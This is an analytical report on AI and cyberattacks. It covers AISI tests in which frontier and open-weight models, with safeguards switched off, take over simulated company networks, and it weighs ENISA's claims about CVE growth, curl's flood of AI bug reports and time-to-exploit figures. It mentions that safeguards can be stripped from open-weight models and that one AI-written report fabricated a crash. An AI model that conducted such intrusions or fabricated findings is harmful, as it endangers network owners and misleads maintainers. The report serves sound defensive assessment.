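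Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the model's true success rate were 75%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so it is probably more reliable than that on this network. Constantin also reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

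*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the machines in its research division without being told how. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which models had not done on any earlier range.

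GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer version cost about 60% less. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

These are the best available figures for what an autonomous attack on a well-protected network costs per attempt. Like the 70 cents for the laboratory ransomware, they cover only computing, not a criminal's other costs.

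The task was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off a Windows protection because the feature did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued since September. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had planned. But real companies make configuration mistakes and miss patches too, often for longer than a few months. Their networks also contain old, forgotten systems, while Zero Energy was small and new. However, most companies now rely on cloud services, which the range left out, so the result may not apply to them.

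The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks suspicious activity, but no security team or AI system investigated alerts and responded to them. A competent team would have had many chances over the 15 hours to notice something and cut the intruder off, but it is unknown how many it would have used. The test resembles an attack on a company that nobody monitors at weekends more than an attack on a large bank.

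### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. The public versions have those safeguards, and OpenAI can watch for misuse and ban accounts. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it in private. For criminals, the capability of the best open-weight model may therefore matter more than that of the best model overall.

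ENISA's estimate that open-weight models may catch up within 9 to 12 months has a weak basis. ENISA does not say which month it counts from, how it would recognise a "similar level of capability", or how it arrived at the figure. The footnote to the estimate cites only a blog post by AISLE, a security start-up.

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding an earlier closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. As of July 2026, the best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on ranges. This put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not show how soon an open-weight model would make the same jump as Mythos Preview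 and GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. The table shows the results on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
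|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version AISI tested) | April 2026 | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models as of July 2026 | – | closed | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as a closed model from five months earlier. It also completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. That success rate should give defenders little reassurance, because an attacker can run the model repeatedly.

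Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It produced no exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked, while the US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with Kimi K3 could take over a weakly defended network but would struggle to break a modern browser.

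Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed hacking data before the weights came out. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. If Moonshot did remove the data, that did not stop the model from matching Mythos 5 on these ranges. Perhaps a model that is good enough at programming and running computer systems needs little special training to attack them.

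Mythos 5 came out in June, so AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. ENISA's estimate of 9 to 12 months now looks too long. That period would end between January and April 2027 if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, or between April and July 2027 if counted from ENISA's paper. An open-weight model that matches the slightly stronger Mythos 5 was available for download in November 2026, seven months after the announcement and four months after the paper.

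That comparison is based on three ranges. Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench shows that a model can be much closer to the frontier in one skill than in another. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy, which the newest OpenAI models can break into every time. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up with the models that alarmed ENISA in the spring but still be well behind the best ones.

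They are also cheap. AISI estimated in July that a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others, so its price per run makes it look like better value than it is. For a fairer comparison, AISI looked only at puzzles that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per puzzle, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

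Attackers also have to pay for failed runs. If a run of Kimi K3 cost $46, the same as a run of GLM-5.2, one takeover of The Last Ones would cost about $460 on average, because only one run in ten succeeds. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours of work, so an attacker who had been hiring experts would save a lot by using the model. Only evidence from real attacks, not tests, could show whether criminals are making this saving.

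### Could experts do the same with older models?

ENISA also writes that existing models "when coupled with skilled security experts can yield comparative results", and cites the same AISLE post. If this is right, skilled attackers did not need to wait for Mythos or for an open-weight copy of it. AISLE's argument could be correct, but AISLE is a security company without its own frontier model, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that they can get good protection without one.

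According to Epoch AI's summary, AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. This is narrower than ENISA's version of the claim, because recognising a flaw once you know where to look is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model spots that flaw 90% of the time when shown the right function. If the model also raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless functions, a search of the whole program will produce about 200 false alarms. At half an hour each, an expert would need about 100 hours to check them.

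An expert with a small model could still find the flaw, so ENISA's sentence may be literally true. But most of the cost would be the expert's time. According to Epoch AI, Mythos' advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it saves this time. It raises fewer false alarms, partly because it tests its own guesses, and it is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

The best independent evidence for AISLE's position comes from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos then found only one minor flaw, which suggests that earlier models had left little for it to find. The evidence on writing exploits counts against AISLE's position. Kimi K3, though newer than Mythos Preview, could not write one full exploit on ExploitBench, even with a description of each flaw.

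Neither result settles the question, because neither compares experts using older models with Mythos working alone. AISI's ranges don't make that comparison either, because the models in them work without human help. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker. A proper test would give two groups of experts the same targets and the same amount of time, one group with an older model and the other with a newer one, and count how many targets each group broke into.

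Such a test would also show how much expert time each break-in still takes. A spy agency with many trained staff might do about as well with an older model as with Mythos, at least against a few important targets. A gang that wants to attack thousands of small firms cannot assign an expert to each, so the model's ability to work alone matters most for that kind of attack.

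## AI and the number of software flaws found

The discovery of software flaws is the stage of an attack that ENISA itself calls industrialised. It is also the easiest stage to measure, because many of those flaws end up in the public CVE list.

In its July paper, ENISA supports the claim with an account from an unnamed industry representative. This person's organisation used to receive a few hundred reports of possible flaws a year, about a hundred of which were given a CVE number. It had about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. Once it used frontier AI tools, the number "jumped to about 500 per day".

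This is a single account that outsiders cannot check. The last figure, 500 a day, cannot be the number of CVEs one organisation published for any length of time. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which counts CVE records by month, about 190 CVEs a day were published worldwide in April 2026 and 260 a day in June, when ENISA finished its paper. Most likely, the organisation's tools flagged 500 possible flaws a day and nobody had yet checked most of them. If so, the figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones, which count flaws that already had a CVE number. The rise from 80 to 500 a quarter is more informative because it uses the same unit throughout.

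### The public count

The CVE list has grown every year since 2022, and fastest in 2026, based on totals of Epoch AI's monthly figures.

| Year | CVEs published | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | – |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, January to November | 106,057 | +150% on the same months of 2025 |

Most of the increase came in the second half of the year. There were 4,275 new CVEs in January, 7,815 in June and 17,223 in November.

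A CVE count measures how many flaws people have catalogued, so it can rise without anyone finding more flaws. In 2024, for example, the developers of the Linux kernel began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes. Much of the growth in early 2026 also came from cataloguing, as staff at the code-hosting site GitHub gave CVE numbers to old flaws that had previously appeared only in its own database. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that GitHub had published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, compared with 785 a year earlier. Flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total.

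This explanation did not hold for long. Gamblin forecast 5,593 CVEs for November, about a third of the actual number, and the year's total passed the full-year forecast of 65,632 in September. GitHub's old entries are unlikely to account for the difference, since Gamblin expected them to run out.

AI is the obvious candidate for the cause of the increase, but its share is hard to measure. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, as saying that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Yet by 9 November VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Both can be true, because many other people search with AI and rarely say which tool they used. Bressers' claim is therefore an expert's judgement rather than a count, but the timing supports it, as growth sped up in the months after Claude Mythos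 and its rivals appeared.

The new flaws do not look more trivial than the old ones, judging by their severity scores. About half of the CVEs with a score were rated high or critical in both January and November. But Epoch AI uses the software maker's own score where there is one, and these scores mainly reflect how much damage an exploit could do, not how likely anyone is to write one.

Public databases are struggling to keep up. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries so that security teams can decide what to fix first. NIST used to aim to do this for every entry. In April 2026 it announced that it would do so only for entries that meet certain criteria, according to CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2026), a bulletin from Austria's national response team. In Epoch AI's data, which also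 includes scores from other sources, the share of new CVEs without a severity score rose from 4% in January to 9% in November. ENISA warned in July that it might need more capacity to handle a large wave of new flaws.

### Flaws in widely used programs

The makers of some of the world's most heavily tested software have reported sharp increases in the number of flaws found. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 of the flaws fixed in version 148 of the Firefox browser, and a newer model found 271 of those fixed in version 150. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 76 security flaws in March 2026 and 423 in April, according to figures republished by the consultancy Certitude. But it published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of the year, so many of these fixes must have shared a CVE number or had none. The public count therefore leaves out some flaws that AI found. It also includes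 some flaws that were not new.

Microsoft's monthly updates averaged about 100 advisories before June. Cisco's research unit, Talos, counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. That is over 20 times the number of CVEs that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic almost six months later. Some of the gap must come from partners who publish under their own names, and some from flaws still waiting for a fix. Some of the 10,000 may also have turned out to be less serious than Anthropic thought.

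A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program is safe, as curl shows. Mythos had found only one minor flaw in curl in the spring, and on 24 August curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had both run out of findings. The next day he had 29 new reports from AISLE, the start-up behind ENISA's claim about older models and experts. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that six of them became CVEs within days. Fort works for AISLE, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that the company has found 35 curl CVEs in about a year, more than anyone else. Stenberg also credits its "team of skilled humans", so AISLE's staff may have contributed as much as its models.

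### Cheap to find, expensive to check

In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* (21 April 2026), CERT-EU argues that for decades software makers spent too little on looking for flaws, because the search was expensive and customers rewarded new features instead. CERT-EU calls the flaws left in the code "security debt". Now that AI has made searching cheap, people are finding them all at once, so on this view the surge in reports does not mean that software is getting worse.

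Before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU used publicly available models to build a system of AI agents, each looking for a different kind of flaw. The agents found exploitable flaws in applications already in use and wrote patches for them. CERT-EU concludes that any well-resourced attacker could build something similar. It gave no figures for how many flaws the system found or what each one cost to find.

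CERT-EU says each new generation of models cuts the cost of the same analysis roughly tenfold, but it cites no source. The search becomes cheaper for both attackers and defenders, but defenders still have to check what it finds.

Checking the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour reviewing each one, the review would cost $128,000. Cutting the price of the scan by 90% with the next generation of models would therefore reduce the total cost by only about 0.2%. A sensible team would not review every finding by hand, but engineers' time would still make up most of the cost if they reviewed only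 the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high-severity.

### How curl went from junk to overload

The first problem AI caused for curl was fake reports. In one that Stenberg shows, the faulty function did not exist, and the reporter's AI had made up the crash and the technical output that seemed to prove it. So many of these arrived during 2025 that curl stopped paying for reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl ended its bug bounty, the scheme that paid people for finding flaws, on 1 February 2026 but continued to accept reports. Its current policy still invites them, without a reward. ENISA is therefore wrong to write that curl shut down its disclosure programme in January 2026.

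The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in open-source software, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March. ENISA blames a surge of AI-assisted reports of mixed quality. HackerOne (2026), which runs the programme, instead says that AI had led to the discovery of more flaws than open-source projects could fix, while 80% of the programme's rewards had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. The programme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed and fixed, so pausing it removed a reason to search but did not stop anyone from sending reports to the projects themselves.

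By then the quality of reports to curl was already improving. In April, Stenberg said that 15 to 16% of them described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. Developers of about 30 other programs, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that fake reports had practically disappeared. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

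The reports got better, but there were also more of them, so the work did not get easier. According to *The pressure* (2026), curl was getting more than one a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in a weekly update that it got about ten a day for several days in October. A good report also takes longer to deal with than an obvious fake. Stenberg estimates that understanding a good report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

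In November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email from a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the team found when it checked them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

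The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases, which is impressive for code as well tested as curl's. It was much less accurate at identifying which problems mattered. The share that counted as vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. But the maintainers still had to assess whether each problem mattered, and that work takes up their time.

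Such work can pile up quickly. Suppose a project receives 50 reports a day and can check 40. The queue grows by ten a day and reaches 3,650 after a year, when a new report waits about three months to be checked. If one in ten describes a real vulnerability, the queue contains 365 of them, and the project does not know which they are. If the reports were more detailed and each took a quarter longer to check, the project could check only 32 a day, and the queue would reach 6,570 after a year instead of 3,650.

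A project can get to serious flaws sooner by reading the most alarming reports first. This works less well when reporters exaggerate, as they do at curl. Stenberg says people almost never understate a problem, and over 90% of submissions turn out to be of low or medium severity.

Because of the bottleneck in triage, curl has asked people since 26 October to report these lesser flaws in public, where anyone can help to check and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before the fix is out, but says he saw no way to avoid it.

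### Why more known flaws need not mean more attacks

The CVE list mostly records flaws that somebody wanted fixed, and an attacker who finds a flaw has a strong incentive to keep it secret. A rise in the count is therefore better evidence of increased discovery by defenders than of increased discovery by attackers. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update and one of the 1,415 in October's. The October count of exploited flaws dates from release day, so it leaves out any later attacks.

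VulnCheck estimates that about 1.4% of software flaws are ever exploited and says that this share has remained stable. Even with a stable share, the number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows. If the share applies to each year's new CVEs, there would be about 670 exploited flaws among those from 2025 and 1,400 among the first 100,000 from 2026.

Other counts show a smaller rise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Talos found that additions to this list rose by 37% in a year, while CVEs rose by 105%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower definition, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

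All these sources suggest that attackers are using more flaws than before, though probably not in proportion to the number found. None of them counts attacks, so a flaw that a spy agency uses against a single ministry adds as much to the total of exploited flaws as one that a ransomware gang uses against thousands of companies.

Finding flaws can also reduce the number of attacks, because a flaw that everyone has patched is no longer a target. CERT-EU expects this to produce safer software eventually, and Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. How soon this would hinder attackers depends on whether defenders find the same flaws as they do. At curl, people using similar tools often report the same flaw independently, which suggests that considerable overlap is likely. But AISLE's 29 reports after two empty lists show that different tools can find different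 flaws, so an attacker with an unusual method may find some that defenders miss. Overlap also has a drawback, because an attacker with the same tool can find a flaw while the report of it waits in the queue.

Disclosure also helps attackers, as the gateway example showed. Stenberg says whenever curl announces new flaws, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. These researchers report what they find, but criminals can run the same search. AI-written reports also often include code that triggers the flaw. Writing that code used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job, and once the report is public, the code gives attackers a head start on an exploit.

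Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws to attackers quickly writing exploits for the most dangerous ones, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. One of the researchers, Kelli Vanderlee, suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws, but called this only a possibility. If that is right, attackers are basing some of their attacks on flaws that defenders found and published.

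The effect on a particular user depends on whether they install the update. In October, curl released a new version several weeks early because of one serious flaw, and the release also fixed 21 others, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Installing it removed all 22 flaws, but users who kept the old version still had the same flaws, which attackers could now read about.

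## How quickly flaws are exploited after disclosure

Once a patch is out, the danger to people who have not installed it depends on how soon attackers act. The second half of the Euronews headline, that AI is "shrinking the time for exploitation", refers to this interval. In July, ENISA wrote that attackers can "weaponise" new flaws within 15 minutes of disclosure, that the median time from first access to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes, and that the gap between discovering a flaw and weaponising it is "approaching zero". It also warned that attackers are likely to have exploits before fixes come out, which it called "negative time-to-exploit".

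These claims are about different intervals. Suppose a manufacturer announces the gateway flaw on Monday morning. Somebody publishes a working exploit on Wednesday morning, and on Friday morning a gang uses it to enter a law firm's network and has copied the firm's files two hours later. The time from disclosure to the first exploit is two days, from disclosure to the first attack four days, and from first access to theft two hours. An AI model that wrote the exploit in an hour would shorten the first interval and probably the second, but not necessarily the third.

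Exploits can appear sooner without attacks doing the same, because many exploits never lead to a known attack. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, examined 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025 and found public code demonstrating the flaw for 2.6% of them. More than half of that code appeared within a week. But Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, knew of no attacks on 72% of the 2023 flaws that had public exploit code, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

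### The 15-minute and 72-minute figures

ENISA's footnote for these two figures leads to a news story. The UK edition, SecurityBrief UK's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes* (2026), does not mention 15 minutes. That figure appears in the report behind the story, *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. Unit 42 wrote that attackers start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement, which is a much smaller step than weaponising it.

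Scanning means contacting many internet addresses to see which ones run the affected product. In the gateway example, scanning would give attackers a list of targets but not a method for breaking into them.

The figure is also five years old. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Xpanse Researchers Identify Missing Metric for a Modern SOC* (2021) reports that the company monitored 50 million internet addresses belonging to 50 large businesses from January to March 2021. Most scans began 15 to 60 minutes after a CVE announcement, so 15 minutes was the fast end of the usual range. Ordinary software could already contact every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. The post promotes a product for finding exposed systems before attackers do. Since the measurement predates ChatGPT by more than a year, it cannot be evidence that AI sped up exploitation.

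Unit 42 found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The median across the whole data set was two days. By presenting 72 minutes as the median, ENISA made the typical theft look about 40 times faster than it was.

The fourfold speed-up among the fastest quarter of incidents required only a small increase in very fast thefts. The share of incidents in which attackers stole data within an hour rose from 19% to 22%. This was enough to lower the cut-off for the fastest quarter sharply because, in 2024, only about 6% of incidents fell between one hour and that year's cut-off of 285 minutes. Unit 42 gives no median for 2024, so its figures don't show whether the typical theft became faster.

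Unit 42's data come from more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025, all of which predate Claude Mythos. About 65% of the victims had their headquarters in the US, and the company says its sample leans towards larger organisations and cases that reveal new trends.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the post that launched the report, attributes the acceleration to AI. The report itself acknowledges that much of the attackers' use of AI happens on their own systems, where Unit 42 cannot observe it directly. Palo Alto Networks sells automated defences, so it benefits if customers believe that people are too slow to respond. By May the company was using an even more extreme figure as a headline, in *39 Seconds* (2026).

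Criminals can also speed up attacks by organising their work differently. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's annual report, describes gangs that break into a network and then hand it over to another gang, such as a ransomware specialist. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first gang increasingly installing the second gang's tools during the original infection, which requires cooperation but not AI.

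### The Zero Day Clock

ENISA's claim that the gap between a flaw's "discovery" and its exploitation is "approaching zero" comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. However, the site measures the gap from disclosure. A manufacturer may know about a flaw for months before disclosing it, so the two starting points can give very different results.

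According to the Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws with 2018 CVE numbers to zero for those with 2025 numbers. The site covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of all CVEs, so a median of zero does not mean that attackers exploit the typical new flaw on the day it becomes public.

Much of the fall may come from how the site collects its data. It groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so by the May 2026 audit, attackers had had about eight years to exploit a flaw from early 2018 but little more than four months for one from January 2026. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws after 0, 2, 30, 300 and 900 days. An audit after eight years would count all five and find a median of 30 days, while an audit after four months would count only the first three and find a median of 2 days, even though the attackers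 were equally fast.

Statisticians call this censoring, and Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* warns that dropping unfinished cases biases every estimate of this kind. Censoring affects the site's 2026 figures most, because attackers had the least time to exploit those flaws. Those figures also cover only 44 flaws, so a few cases could change them a lot.

The oldest figures, by contrast, can overstate the delay. CISA's list of exploited flaws, one of the site's main sources, did not exist until November 2021, and it records when CISA added a flaw rather than when the first attack took place. A flaw first attacked in 2018 could therefore appear in the data with a delay of more than three years. The site partly corrects for this by using the dates of published exploits for older flaws, but those dates don't show when attacks began either. Delays that are too long at the start of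 the series exaggerate the decline, as do delays that are too short at the end.

The disclosure dates are also unreliable. The site uses the day a flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database, which Tenable found happens 15 days after disclosure on average. If a manufacturer discloses a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 11 March and the database adds it on 16 March, the site records the time to exploitation as minus five days and calls the flaw a zero-day, even though customers had ten days' warning.

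Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, reports that the site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while the commercial database VulnDB counted 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in showing that free data are worse, but the date problem is real and would raise the site's count. Cortes, who also works for a security company, gives a less extreme estimate in *More code and faster attacks mean a rethink for vulnerability management*, with a median of five days from disclosure to exploitation for high and critical flaws in 2025.

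### How an average can fall below zero

ENISA's source for negative time to exploit is a blog post by the security company Suzu Labs, *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). The post repeats Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average seven days before the patch was released. Mandiant sells incident response, but its estimates cover flaws going back to 2018. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects all of Mandiant's estimates, which the table compares with the Zero Day Clock.

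| Year of the flaws | Mandiant: mean days from patch to exploitation | Zero Day Clock: median days from database entry to exploitation | Flaws in the Zero Day Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 771 | 273 |
| 2019 | 63 | 485 | 295 |
| 2020 | 44 | 231 | 359 |
| 2021 | 32 | 68 | 486 |
| 2022 | 32 | 68 | 450 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 505 |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 620 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 0.0 | 483 |
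| 2026 (to May) | – | 0.0 | 44 |

Both series fall steeply, but they disagree by a factor of 12 about 2018, which shows how much depends on the data and definitions.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit one flaw 200 days before its patch, another 10 days before, and three more 1, 3 and 6 days after, the mean is minus 40 days but the median is plus 1 day. The 200-day zero-day attack accounts for nearly all of the difference. xm4ch1ne wrongly writes that a negative value means the median flaw came under attack before the patch.

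A positive mean can also mislead. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers used 97, or 70%, as zero-days, so the median flaw was exploited before its patch. The mean was still five days after the patch, because attackers first exploited some of the other flaws much later. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* puts the zero-day share at 62% in 2021 and 2022, when the mean was 32 days. So by the time the mean fell below zero in 2024, attackers had for years been exploiting most of the flaws in Mandiant's sample before they were patched.

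The mean also depends on the mix of flaws. If attackers begin exploiting zero-days 20 days before the patch on average and n-days 30 days after it, a sample with 62% zero-days has a mean of minus 1 day. Raising that share to 70% lowers the mean to minus 5 days, even though attackers are no faster with either kind.

N-days are the better test of whether customers have less time than before to install a patch. In 2023, attackers exploited 12% of the n-days in Mandiant's sample within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Only two of the 41 took more than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. Some of this drop could be because the study came out the following year, too early to count some slower exploits, but the change is large enough that attackers were probably getting faster.

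### How much of the change is due to AI?

Most of the fall happened too early for AI to explain it. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024. No model solved any of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles until April 2025. Earlier models may have helped attackers write scripts or understand announcements, but they could not do much of the expert work of turning a difficult flaw into an exploit.

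Other data show the same early acceleration. In Rapid7's *The Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report*, attackers exploited 56% of 50 notable flaws from 2022 within seven days of disclosure. That was up 87% from 2020, which implies a share of about 30% that year. Rapid7 sells vulnerability management and chose flaws that had attracted attention, so both shares are probably too high for exploited flaws in general. The rise is hard to attribute to AI, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Tom's Hardware nevertheless attributed the Zero Day Clock's decline since 2021 to AI.

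Attackers' greater use of zero-days is one alternative explanation. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google counted 97 zero-days exploited that year, over 50% more than in 2022. The record at that point was 106, in 2021, so the number went up and down before capable models existed. Kutscher links the figure of minus seven days to espionage groups that attack routers and remote-access gateways, where the usual security software cannot run. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

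Better detection can also lower the mean. When investigators discover that an attack began earlier than previously known, the time to exploit falls even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Kutscher mentions malware that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. In a sample of 138 flaws, moving the first known attack back 400 days for just two would lower the mean by almost six days, about as much as it fell between 2024 and 2025. Mandiant may exclude such extreme cases, since prog.world notes that it adjusted the 2023 data before arriving at five days. CPO Magazine reports that many dates of first exploitation are unpublished or known only to the month or quarter, which makes a change of a few days hard to interpret.

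Security researchers sometimes publish exploits before most customers are protected, which also helps attackers, even when no AI is involved. The earlier Kenna Security study *Responsible Exposure?* found that exploit code already existed for more than half of the vulnerabilities in its sample when their CVEs were published. About a third had public exploit code before a patch was available.

Mandiant's Kutscher writes that attackers were using AI to work faster in 2025, but that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and badly run systems. Mandiant's owner, Google, sells AI-powered defences and could gain from fear of AI, which makes this statement more persuasive than a similar one from a company with nothing to gain.

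A large effect in 2026 is still possible. In the article on ENISA's November report, Zorz writes that attackers can turn a new flaw into a working attack within days, and sometimes within hours or minutes. That is plausible given what models can do in tests, but Zorz does not say how often it happens. CISA's list grew faster in 2026, but it lacks dates of first attack, so it is weak evidence of how quickly flaws were exploited. The best sign of a change is that Google's threat researchers attribute the year's rise in exploited flaws to quickly written exploits rather than to many new zero-days.

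If they are right, the mean time to exploit could rise, making attackers look slower, even as they get faster. For example, if attackers exploited 70 zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and 30 n-days an average of 20 days after it, the mean would be minus 8 days. If AI then let them exploit 90 n-days in an average of 5 days, with the zero-days unchanged, the mean would rise to about minus 6 because n-days would make up more of the sample.

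A better measure would be the share of newly patched flaws, excluding zero-days, that attackers exploit within 7 or 30 days of the actual disclosure date. Waiting 30 days before counting each flaw would remove the bias towards recent ones. Decoy systems that have recorded attacks in the same way since before 2025 would help distinguish faster attacks from better detection.

In 2023, attackers quickly exploited an easy flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plug-in for online shops, once an exploit was available. They took much longer with a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because a reliable attack had to get past several memory protections. If AI is now doing this kind of expert work, the delay before exploitation should shrink most for difficult flaws, particularly after the release of a capable model that criminals can run themselves. Traces of AI in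 the exploits would be further evidence that AI was the cause. If the delay shrank equally for easy and difficult flaws, or began shrinking before such models were available, AI would be a less likely cause.

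## What European incident counts show

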